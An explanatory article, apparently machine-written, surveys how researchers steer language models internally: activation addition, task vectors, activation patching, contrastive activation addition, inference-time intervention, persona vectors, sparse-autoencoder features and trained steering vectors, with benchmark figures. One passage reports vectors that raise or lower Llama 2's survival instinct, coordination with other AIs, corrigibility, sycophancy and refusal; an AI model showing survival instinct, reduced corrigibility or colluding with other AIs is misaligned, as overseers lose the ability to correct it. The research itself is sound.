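# Steering language models with activation addition, task vectors and fact editing: results and limits

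## What does it mean to change a language model from the inside?

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Users normally change what a model writes by rewording the prompt, and developers do so by training it further. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also changed the numbers inside the model directly. They add a vector to the values the model computes while it runs, add or subtract whole sets of trained parameters, or edit the parameters that help the model recall a single fact.

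Some of these methods need no training, which makes them attractive as tools. They also serve as experiments. If adding a certain vector reliably makes a model write about weddings, researchers have learned something about how the model represents weddings, though how much is disputed.

### From a token to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text in a stack of similar layers. When a model receives the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", it first converts each token into an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) learned in training. In GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many experiments on this subject, each vector has 1,600 entries. At this stage, the vector for the last token, "in", contains no information about Paris or towers.

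The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Each layer has two parts, and the first is a set of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query at "in" with the keys at "in" and every earlier position, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by a fourth learned matrix and adds it to the stream at "in". This can bring information about the Eiffel Tower to that position.

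The second part of the layer, the feed-forward network or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), treats each position separately. It projects the vector into a larger space, applies a nonlinear function to every entry and projects the result back to the original size. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe attention as mainly routing and combining information, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. They write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a sum:

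$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and the other terms are the outputs of the two parts of each layer. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare the stream to a shared memory, because layers add to it rather than overwrite it. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove one term, swap it for another, or add a term that the model never computed, and the later layers will process the altered sum like any other.

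After the last layer the model takes the dot product of the final vector at "in" with an output vector for each token in the vocabulary. The results are the logits, one raw score per token, and a last softmax converts them into probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,h\cdot u_y}}{\sum_v e^{\,h\cdot u_v}}$$

where $h$ is the final vector for the input $x$ and $u_y$ the output vector of token $y$. If an intervention raises the logit of "Paris" by 1 and leaves the rest alone, the odds of "Paris" against any other token grow by a factor of about 2.7.

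### Weights and activations

The matrices in this account, together with the embeddings and the output vectors, are the model's weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every prompt. An activation is a vector that the model computes internally while processing a particular input, such as the residual stream at some layer or the output of one head. Replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum" in a prompt changes the activations but not the weights.

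Fine-tuning changes a trained model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller collection of examples, such as film reviews with their ratings. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a version that trains fewer numbers. It leaves each original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, so the effective matrix becomes $W + BA$. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with a rank of 8 (the narrow side of $B$ and $A$) adjusts 65,536.

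In-context learning does not change a model's weights. The user puts a few worked examples into the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. For example, *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) gives the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model can complete with "Yellow". Whatever the model has learned about the task from the examples exists only in the activations of that run, so the next run starts without it if the examples are removed.

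### Four families of intervention

Activation addition changes a model's residual stream. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on a contrast pair, two inputs that differ in the property of interest, such as "Love" and "Hate". They subtracted one set of activations from the other and multiplied the difference by a number that sets the steering strength. They then added the result, called a steering vector, to the residual stream while the model processed a new prompt.

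Hendel and colleagues instead took an activation from a prompt with worked examples and inserted it while the model ran on a prompt without them. The model then performed the task as if the examples were there, and reached 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning on their simple tasks. Such an activation is called an in-context task vector. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes a variant in which researchers average activations over many prompts and add the average to the residual stream.

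Task arithmetic works on weights. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues subtracted a model's original weights from its weights after fine-tuning:

$$\tau = \theta_{\mathrm{ft}} - \theta_{\mathrm{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and the original model as $\theta$, the formula gives back the fine-tuned model. The more interesting cases are a negative $\lambda$ and a sum of the differences from several tasks. Fact editing also changes weights, but far fewer of them. It aims to change the model's answer about one fact, for instance to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while keeping all other answers the same.

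| Method | What changes | When | How researchers find the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | The residual stream at chosen layers and positions | During each run | They subtract the activations of a contrast pair |
| In-context task vector | The activation at one position | During each run | They take it from a prompt with worked examples |
| Task arithmetic | The weights that fine-tuning altered | Once, before the model runs | They subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones |
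| Fact editing | A small share of the weights, usually in MLP layers | Once, before the model runs | They locate weights that matter for the fact and compute an update that yields the new answer |

Only activation addition and in-context task vectors are strictly inference-time methods, meaning that they act while a trained model is running. An engineer can switch a steering vector off between sentences. Task arithmetic and fact editing produce a new model, which applies the change to every later prompt, along with any unintended changes in output. As Ilharco and colleagues point out, the new model needs no more computing resources to run than the old one.

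The distinction between changing activations and changing weights is less sharp than the table suggests. Turner and colleagues compare their vectors to "virtual bias terms". A bias is a constant that a layer adds to its output whatever the input, so adding the same vector at every position of every run is equivalent to storing it among the weights as an ordinary bias.

The name "task vector" is confusing because it refers to two different objects. Ilharco and colleagues coined it for a difference between weights. Hendel and colleagues then used it for an activation, citing "a similar motivation" in a footnote. In a model like GPT-2 XL, a weight task vector has about 1.5 billion entries, one per parameter, while Hendel's in-context task vector has 1,600. The two can't be added together, and a result about one applies to the other only by analogy. Some recent work makes the difference explicit,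 such as *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026), which uses the term "weight-space task vector".

### Concepts as directions

Adding a vector to an activation can change the topic of a text without garbling it. The usual explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space. If $\phi$ is the direction for a concept, the projection $\phi\cdot h$ measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation $h$, and adding a positive multiple of $\phi$ strengthens it. One activation can have large projections on many concept directions at once, such as "tallness", "symmetry", "peak" and perhaps even "Matterhorn" in an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025).

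The idea descends from work on word vectors, lists of numbers that represent single words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported regularities of the form

$$\mathrm{emb}(\text{king}) - \mathrm{emb}(\text{queen}) \approx \mathrm{emb}(\text{man}) - \mathrm{emb}(\text{woman}),$$

which suggest that one fixed vector leads from male words to their female counterparts. The regularity was patchier than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, recall that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reached 75 per cent accuracy on one collection of such analogies and fell below 30 per cent on a larger one.

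Researchers disagree about how well the linear representation hypothesis holds for language models. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the empirical support as overwhelming, while Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Part of the disagreement comes from the wording. The strong version is that all features a network uses are linear directions. Counterexamples have refuted it, since transformers represent the days of the week on a circle and some represent numbers along a spiral. The weak version is that some features are linear directions. Lee and colleagues object that no experiment could refute this, because a defender can always reply that the hypothesis didn't cover the feature that failed the test. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that the hypothesis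 is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of test inputs. An experiment by Neel Nanda and colleagues shows why the definition of the feature matters. They used a small transformer that Kenneth Li and others had trained on moves of the board game Othello, and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that find a direction, on its activations. Probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player whose turn it was reached 99 per cent. The activations contained the information about the board in both cases, but it corresponded to a direction only when the pieces were described relative to the player whose turn it was.

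A successful probe doesn't show whether the model uses the direction it finds. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, where a linear classifier can read the feature off the activation, from its use, where changing the activation changes the output accordingly. Steering provides evidence about use. The mathematical arguments for linear structure apply to the last layer, just before the logits, but experiments mostly find the clearest directions and the most effective steering in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

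Superposition complicates this further. Models seem to represent more features than their activations have dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* argues that, as a result, a direction researchers compute from a limited set of contrast pairs may contain traces of other features that happened to vary along with the intended one. Even where a concept does have a direction, the vector researchers compute for it may differ somewhat from that direction.

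### Activation patching

Researchers use activation patching to find out which activations matter for an output. They replace an activation in one run with the activation from another run and measure the effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains the method with three runs.

1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations.
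2. In the corrupted run, it processes "The Colosseum is in", and "Rome" becomes the likely answer.
3. In the patched run, it processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher overwrites one activation, for example the output of a single MLP layer, with the stored value from the clean run.

If the answer now moves back towards "Paris", the restored activation carried information that separates the two landmarks. Zhang and Nanda recommend measuring the movement with the logit difference $LD$, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", scaled so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery:

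$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If the difference is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching, the restored activation recovers 6 of the 8 points, or 75 per cent. The researcher repeats this for every layer and position to map where the relevant information is. Researchers still use such ratios. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters in words, keeps only prompt pairs whose clean and corrupted scores differ by more than 0.5, so that there is a difference to restore.

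Researchers can also patch in the other direction, inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that restoring a clean activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while inserting a corrupted one tests whether the clean activation was necessary. They give the hypothetical example of a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two. In a run on random words, restoring the head's output does not bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's output does, because that output already includes the results of the earlier steps. A researcher who tested only for sufficiency would therefore find the neuron but miss the head.

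The choice of prompts limits what patching can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching between a prompt about Angela Merkel's country and one about Joe Biden's will pick out components that distinguish the two politicians, but not a component that handles political leaders in general, because that component behaves the same in both runs. The results also depend on how the subject is corrupted. Some experimenters add random noise to its embeddings instead of replacing it with another subject. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual questions in GPT-2 XL and found that restoring groups of MLP layers gave a peak effect two to five times higher with noise. The clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared when they swapped the subject instead. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that no ordinary text produces.

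## How is a steering vector made and applied?

Activation addition adds a vector to the model's own activation, at a strength the experimenter chooses, whereas activation patching replaces the activation with a value from another run. Steering vectors slightly predate activation addition. Nishant Subramani and colleagues found them in 2022 by gradient descent, which required a new search for every vector. Turner and colleagues calculated the vector by subtraction instead. Most later methods still add a vector, but they differ in how researchers obtain it, where they add it and how strongly.

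### Activation addition step by step

Besides the prompt they want to steer, researchers need a contrast pair, a layer $l$ and a steering strength $c$.

1. They pad the shorter half of the pair with spaces until both halves have the same number of tokens.
2. They run the model on each half and record the residual stream at the input to layer $l$.
3. They subtract the second recording from the first, $v = h_+ - h_-$.
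4. They run the model on the user's prompt up to layer $l$, add $cv$ to the stream at the first token positions, and let the remaining layers continue from the altered values.

Step 3 gives one vector per token position, so for a contrast pair longer than one token, the "steering vector" is a short sequence of vectors. These are added at the start of the prompt, and later positions receive none. Attention heads at the later positions still attend to the altered ones, so the change can affect every token the model generates.

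Suppose a model's residual stream had only two entries. The first half of the pair gives $h_+ = (3,1)$ and the second $h_- = (1,2)$, so the steering vector is $v = (2,-1)$. The user's prompt gives $h = (0,2)$. With a strength of 2, the model continues from

$$h + 2v = (0,2) + (4,-2) = (4,0).$$

The dot product with $v$, which measures how far the activation points in the steering direction, has risen from −2 to 8. A strength of −2 would push the activation the other way, to $(-4,4)$. A strength of 50 would give $(100,-48)$, which barely reflects the user's prompt. Similarly, when Turner and colleagues set the strength of a weddings vector to 100, GPT-2 XL kept mentioning weddings but no longer wrote coherent sentences.

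The subtraction matters because $h_+$ alone contains much besides the property of interest, such as information that the prompt is one English word at the start of a text. Subtracting cancels whatever the two prompts' activations share. Turner and colleagues report that "Love" minus an empty prompt failed to soften the continuation of "I hate you because", while "Love" minus "Hate" turned it into a declaration of love.

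No formula gives the right layer or strength, so Turner and colleagues tried combinations, usually strengths between 3 and 20 and layers between 6 and 24 of GPT-2 XL's 48. They also tried many contrast pairs before choosing the ones they show, and printed the most convincing of three completions for each. Their examples therefore show better results than the method typically produces.

Turner and colleagues tested whether a steering vector does more than add an extra word to the prompt. They took the embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added their difference at layer 20. This made completions of "I think you're" barely angrier, whereas the normal vector, recorded at layer 20, produced a stream of insults. They conclude that most of the processing that turns the word into something that steers happens in the first 20 layers. However, vectors in the early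 layers are also much shorter than those at layer 20, so length may explain part of the difference. In a second comparison, which doesn't have this problem, writing "weddings" in front of a sentence made GPT-2 XL clearly worse at predicting sentences on other subjects, but adding the weddings vector did not.

### What the first experiments found

That comparison used perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words that actually appear in a text. Turner and colleagues built a vector by subtracting the activations for a space from those for "weddings", then measured perplexity on sentences from 300,000 web documents, half of them about weddings. Steering multiplied perplexity by 0.875 on the wedding documents and by 0.994 on the rest. Putting the word in the prompt instead gave factors of 0.890 and 1.132.

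GPT-2 XL then continued the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". Without steering, about 2 per cent of completions contained a word such as "bride" or "married". With the vector added at layer 6, the best layer, over 90 per cent did. One such word was enough for a completion to count, so the figure measures topic and is weak evidence of quality. For a range of other one-word topics, except "art", steering raised the share of completions on the topic by 5 to 20 per cent, as judged by GPT-3.5.

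The effects on toxicity were smaller. Turner and colleagues gave two later models openings that tend to lead to offensive text, and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity classifier. Adding the love–hate vector lowered the average score from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT, a 2022 model from Meta, and from 0.114 to 0.108 in LLaMA-3. Disfluency, measured as the continuation's perplexity under a separate GPT-3 model, rose from 8.9 to 13.8 in OPT and from 6.3 to 6.7 in LLaMA-3. When the task was to continue a negative film review positively, steering raised LLaMA-3's success rate from 42 to 67 per cent, but also raised its disfluency from 6.1 to 15.2.

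GPT-2 XL answered factual questions about as well with the weddings vector as without it. These experiments date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are small by today's standards. They showed that a vector made from the difference between two prompts can change the topic or tone of a text in a predictable direction, though a given pair may not work. In one published failure, a vector meant to make the model follow a rule, built from the prompt "Whenever I say the word goose I follow it with the special phrase AAAAHHHH", made it write gibberish.

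### Averaging over many pairs

A single pair picks up accidents of wording. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. (Later papers often cite the work as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), after its conference version.) Each pair consists of the same two-option question with a different answer letter at the end. A question on corrigibility, the willingness to let people change or correct the system, asks whether the model consents to speaking more slang. "(A" stands for yes and "(B" for no. If $p$ is the question, $c_p$ the letter that matches the behaviour and $c_n$ the other one, the vector for layer $L$ is

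$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n)\in D}\left[a_L(p,c_p) - a_L(p,c_n)\right],$$

where $a_L$ is the residual stream at the position of the answer letter and $D$ the set of questions.

In this format, activations at the answer letter's position always differ between "A" and "B", whatever the question. If the answer that matches the behaviour is "A" about half the time, this difference cancels in the average, leaving the difference due to the behaviour. To check that the activations differed by behaviour, Panickssery and colleagues projected them onto the two directions in which they varied most. In the early layers, the points separated only by letter. About a third of the way through the model, they also began to separate by behaviour. For refusal, this happened quite suddenly, between layers 9 and 10.

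The second change is to add the same vector at every token after the user's prompt, including each token the model generates. Panickssery and colleagues tested the method on the chat versions of Llama 2, a 2023 model family from Meta, and found the strongest effect at layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. The table gives the average probability that the larger model assigned to the matching answer on 50 new questions per behaviour, with the vector subtracted, absent or added once at layer 13.

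| Behaviour | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Myopic reward (preferring a smaller reward now) | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
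| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Panickssery and colleagues write that the method steers all seven behaviours consistently. The table supports this for six of them, but sycophancy became slightly less likely whether they added or subtracted its vector.

The results differ when the model writes freely. GPT-4 rated the smaller model's answers to open questions on a ten-point scale, and adding the sycophancy vector raised the score from 0.58 to 1.26. The refusal score stayed at 4.6 whether the vector was added or subtracted, although refusal had moved as expected on the multiple-choice questions. So a vector taken from answer letters can also affect ordinary text, but its effect on multiple-choice answers doesn't predict its effect on free writing very well. Larger strengths made the text visibly worse, so Panickssery and colleagues kept the strength low. Later work on other chat models found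 that refusal can depend largely on a single direction.

To look for side effects, the researchers tested the larger model on 570 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with each question reduced to two options. Without steering, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. With one of the vectors added or subtracted, the average was between 0.57 and 0.65. Guessing would give 0.5, so the worst case, subtracting the hallucination vector, removed almost half of the model's margin over chance, although the paper describes the effect as not significant.

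Panickssery and colleagues also tested vectors outside the layer and model they came from. The vector from layer 13 still worked when they added it at other layers. It worked even better at some earlier layers than at layer 13, but lost most of its effect from about layer 17. Vectors from the base model, which had not yet had chat training, also steered the chat model, best between layers 10 and 15. This suggests that the direction existed before chat training.

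### Steering selected attention heads

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) intervened on individual attention heads to disturb the model as little as possible. They wanted to make its answers more truthful, and tested this on TruthfulQA, 817 questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. They had noticed that a probe on LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, could tell true answers from false ones 40 percentage points more accurately than the model produced true ones. If the model had information it wasn't using, shifting its activations toward truthful answers might help.

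They first split the questions into 5,918 pairs of a question and a true or false answer. For every head in every layer they recorded the head's output at the last token and trained a linear probe to predict whether the answer was true. For many heads the probe did no better than chance, but for a good number it did much better. The best, the 18th head in layer 14, reached 83.3 per cent. Li and colleagues kept the $K$ heads with the most accurate probes and shifted only their outputs:

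$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \sum_{h} O_{l,h}\left(a_{l,h} + \alpha\,\sigma_{l,h}\,\theta_{l,h}\right)$$

Here $x_l$ is the residual stream, $a_{l,h}$ is the output of head $h$, and $O_{l,h}$ is the matrix that maps this output back into the stream. The direction $\theta_{l,h}$ is either the probe's weight vector or the difference between the head's average activations for true and false answers. It is zero for heads outside the chosen set. The factor $\sigma_{l,h}$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, so a strength of $\alpha = 5$ shifts every chosen head by five standard deviations. The model repeats the shift for each token it generates.

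Like activation addition, this shift adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in each affected layer, because $O_{l,h}$ is a fixed matrix. The method also provides a way to choose that vector from the parts of the model where truth and falsehood are easiest to tell apart.

In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the intervention raised truthfulness on TruthfulQA from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. Because a model can score well on truthfulness by answering "I have no comment" to everything, Li and colleagues' main metric multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. They found that stronger steering made answers less helpful. They also took the steering directions from TruthfulQA, and the improvement was smaller on three benchmarks with other kinds of questions. They say that TruthfulQA covers one aspect of truth, avoiding common misconceptions, and that they make no claim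 about what the shift does inside the model.

### Reading a concept before controlling it

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) treated steering as the second of two steps. Researchers first find where a model represents a concept (representation reading), then alter that representation (representation control). A 2025 survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, organises the field around the same two steps. Zou and colleagues contrast their approach with tracing circuits of individual neurons. They think high-level properties such as honesty are easier to study as patterns across many neurons, much as some neuroscientists study populations of brain cells.

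Their reading method has three steps. First, they design prompts that make the model process the concept. For a concept such as utility or morality, the prompt presents a scenario and ends with "The amount of <concept> is". For a behaviour such as lying, one prompt asks for the behaviour and a reference prompt does not. Second, they record the activations. Third, they fit a linear model, by default with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Applied to differences between paired activations, it returns a steering direction much like the average difference, and it needs no labels to say which text shows more of the concept. However, the concept has to be the largest source of variation. If the pairs differ more in length or style, the analysis will return a direction for length or style instead.

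Zou and colleagues used a direction for honesty, obtained without labels, to raise a model's accuracy on TruthfulQA by 18.1 percentage points, the best result at the time. They also introduced ways to train such changes into a model's weights, so they use "control" to mean more than adding a vector at run time.

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits made by an automated pipeline. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) describes the procedure. For a trait such as "evil" or "sycophantic", the pipeline generates five instructions that call for the trait, five that call for its opposite, and 40 questions. Half the questions are reserved for testing. Pairing each of the other 20 with every instruction gives 100 prompts that call for the trait and 100 that call for its opposite. The model answers every prompt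 ten times, and a second language model judges whether each answer shows the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations on the two sides. Researchers don't have to write contrast pairs by hand, and the answers come from the model they want to steer.

Chen and colleagues used the vectors for monitoring as well as for steering. Before the model answers, they project its activation at the end of the prompt onto the persona vector. A high value means the answer is likely to show the trait. With the steering vector $(2,-1)$ from the two-entry example above, an activation of $(3,1)$ has a dot product of 5 and one of $(1,2)$ has a dot product of 0. Panickssery and colleagues had seen the same pattern in individual tokens. The activations for "I cannot help" pointed along their refusal vector, and those for a phrase about hacking into a friend's account pointed against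 it.

The same measurement can screen fine-tuning data. Chen and colleagues compared the responses in a training set with the model's own responses to the same questions. If the training responses lie further along the "evil" direction, fine-tuning on them will probably move the model in that direction, and developers can remove the worst examples beforehand. Both uses rely on a correlation between projection and later behaviour, and neither requires the vector to steer well.

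### Sparse autoencoder features as directions

All the methods so far start from a property that somebody has named. A sparse autoencoder works the other way round and produces a large catalogue of directions that researchers label afterwards. It is a small network that takes an activation $h$ and rebuilds it from a few components. In a common version,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d,$$

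where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the error $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$ plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of $f$. The vector $f$ is usually much longer than $h$, but the penalty keeps nearly all its entries at zero for any one input. Each entry has its own column $d_i$ in $W_d$, the direction the network adds to its reconstruction when that entry is active. To steer, researchers pick the entry they want and add $\alpha d_i$ to the residual stream. Anthropic demonstrated the effect publicly in 2024 with a version of its model Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in nearly every conversation.

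Another language model usually writes a feature's label, based on what the texts that most activate the feature appear to have in common. The label therefore describes what activates the feature, and adding the feature's direction may have a different effect. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering, takes its concepts from such labels, 500 for each model layer it tests. A language model gives each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The final score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any of the three is zero. At layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B, the autoencoder's directions scored 0.191, while average differences between texts with and without the concept scored 0.322, even though the concepts came from the autoencoder's labels.

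### Vectors found by training

Researchers can also search for the vector that makes a certain kind of answer most likely. They freeze the model's weights, add a vector $w$ at some layer and adjust its entries by gradient descent on examples. Each example contains an instruction $x$, a normal response $y$ and a response $y^c$ that includes the concept. The simplest objective maximises the probability of $y^c$ while the vector is active. ReFT-r1, the strongest method of this kind in the original AxBench comparison, uses this objective but, during training, applies the vector only to activations in which the concept is already present. It scored 0.630, compared with 0.322 for the average difference.

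A steering vector can also be trained by gradient descent, as in Subramani's 2022 search, except that one vector now has to work for all prompts. This method needs training data. It also carries a risk that plain subtraction largely avoids, because training can produce a vector that raises the probability of the desired text even if the model never uses that direction itself.

Bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO), by Yuanpu Cao and colleagues (2024), compares the two responses instead of looking only at the desired one. As Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, present it, the method computes

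$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_w(y^c\mid x)}{p(y^c\mid x)} - \log\frac{p_w(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)},$$

where $p_w$ is the probability with the vector active and $p$ the probability without it. $\Delta$ is positive if the vector has helped the response with the concept more than the normal one. During training the strength varies at random between −1 and 1. When it is negative, the roles switch and the normal response should win, so the same vector learns to promote the concept in one direction and to suppress it in the other.

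Wu and colleagues suspected that the comparison with the unsteered model holds BiPO back. An answer to a programming question that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge is extremely unlikely without steering, and an objective that ties the model to its normal behaviour will resist it. Their own method, reference-free preference steering (RePS), drops the denominators. For positive strengths it maximises

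$$\Delta^{+} = \frac{\beta^{+}}{|y^c|}\log p_w(y^c\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y|}\log p_w(y\mid x).$$

Dividing by the lengths $|y^c|$ and $|y|$ stops long responses from dominating. The factor $\beta^{+}$ is at least 1 and grows with the gap between the log-probabilities of $y$ and $y^c$ in the unsteered model, so the responses that are least likely under that model receive the most weight.

RePS also trains the same vector for suppression. In this part of the training the normal response should win, and the method removes the component along $w$ from the activation instead of adding a negative multiple:

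$$h - \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(h\cdot w)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

With $w = (2,-1)$ and the steered activation from the first example, $h = (4,0)$, the dot product is 8 and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is 5. The formula subtracts $1.6\,w = (3.2,-1.6)$ and leaves $(0.8,1.6)$, which is at right angles to $w$. The original activation $(0,2)$ has a negative dot product with $w$, so the formula doesn't change it. Subtracting a fixed vector would change both activations. After training, however, Wu and colleagues suppress a concept by adding the vector with a negative strength.

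At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, Wu and colleagues report a score of 0.217 for a single vector trained with BiPO, 0.788 for one trained to maximise the probability of the desired response, and 0.892 for one trained with their own method, RePS. On Gemma-3-27B, the last two scored 1.228 and 1.269. The BiPO score comes from a competing team, but that team gave every method the same tuning budget. The 0.788 is more surprising, because ReFT-r1 has a very similar objective and had scored only 0.630 on the same concepts. Wu and colleagues had tuned their settings more extensively and varied the steering strength during training, which they say made training much more stable. On this model, the details of training seem to have contributed at least as much as the new objective.

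### A strength that varies from token to token

Researchers add each of the vectors described so far with the same strength at every position they steer. Heyman and Vandeputte asked whether a prompt's effect is also equally strong at every token. They had a model write a response under an instruction such as "be sycophantic", then ran the same response through the model without the instruction. They measured the instruction's effect at each token as the difference in activations between the two runs. The effect was large at some tokens and close to zero at many others, in a pattern that looked predictable from the activations themselves.

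They therefore let a small function of the activation set the strength. A prompt steering replacement (PSR) model computes

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h\cdot g + b)\,z,$$

where $z$ is the steering vector, $\alpha$ the overall strength, and training sets $z$, the vector $g$ and the number $b$. The ReLU acts as a gate. Let $z = (2,-1)$, $g = (1,0)$, $b = -1$ and $\alpha = 1$. An activation of $(0,2)$ gives $0 - 1 = -1$, the gate outputs zero and the token stays as it was. An activation of $(3,1)$ gives 2, and the model adds $2z$.

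Heyman and Vandeputte trained PSR's gate and vector to imitate the effect of an instruction in the prompt by minimising the squared difference between the activations under PSR and under the instruction. Alternatively, they maximised the probability of the response the model gave with the instruction. They discarded examples in which the instruction had failed. Some versions of PSR intervene in one layer and others in all layers.

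The persona tests measured how strongly a trait came through when the steering strength was set so that a judge model rated the text's coherence at 80 out of 100. With a vector in one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, the average-difference vector scored 46.1, a constant vector trained to imitate the prompt scored 79.3, and the gated version scored 91.1. About three quarters of the gain came from training and the rest from the gate. With a vector in every layer, the constant version scored 98.9 and the gated version 98.6.

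Results on AxBench were similarly mixed. With steering in one layer of Gemma-2-9B, imitation training scored 0.903 without the gate and 0.900 with it. With steering in all layers, the gate raised the score from 1.053 to 1.120. The gate helped most clearly on a test of format instructions, such as writing the answer in a certain layout. This test used a vector in one layer of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, trained to make the prompted response likely. The model followed 12 per cent of the instructions with a constant vector, the same as without steering, and 63 per cent with the gated version.

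Constant vectors often work even though they are unlike prompts, and a measurement by Heyman and Vandeputte helps to explain why. In the layer where they added a constant vector, the activations were further from the prompted ones than without steering, but a few layers later they were closer. The later layers seem to undo part of the disturbance and keep the part that matches the prompt's effect. However, for several types of format instruction, training PSR to imitate the prompt's activations hardly reduced the error. Heyman and Vandeputte infer that those instructions change the activations along more than one direction, in which case no single vector could reproduce the changes, whatever its strength at each token.

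## Does steering beat prompting and fine-tuning?

Most of the scores so far compare steering vectors with one another. But a user who wants a model to write about the Golden Gate Bridge can ask for that in the prompt, and a developer can fine-tune the model on texts about the bridge. A steering vector is worth using only if it controls the model better than these alternatives, does less damage to its other behavior, or works where they fail.

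### Scoring a steered answer

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, built the benchmark that much of this debate relies on. They steer a model towards a concept while it answers ten general instructions, which they draw at random and which usually have nothing to do with the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the judge model's ratings for the concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$), each from 0 to 2:

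$$O = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{I} + \frac{1}{F}}$$

Two examples from *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) show how the formula works. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, a model steered towards alcohol replied "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave this answer 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, so its score is $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. When asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model steered towards China wrote a guide to Beijing. This answer also got 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency, but 0 for relevance. The ordinary average of these ratings is 1, but the harmonic mean is 0 because one of them is 0.

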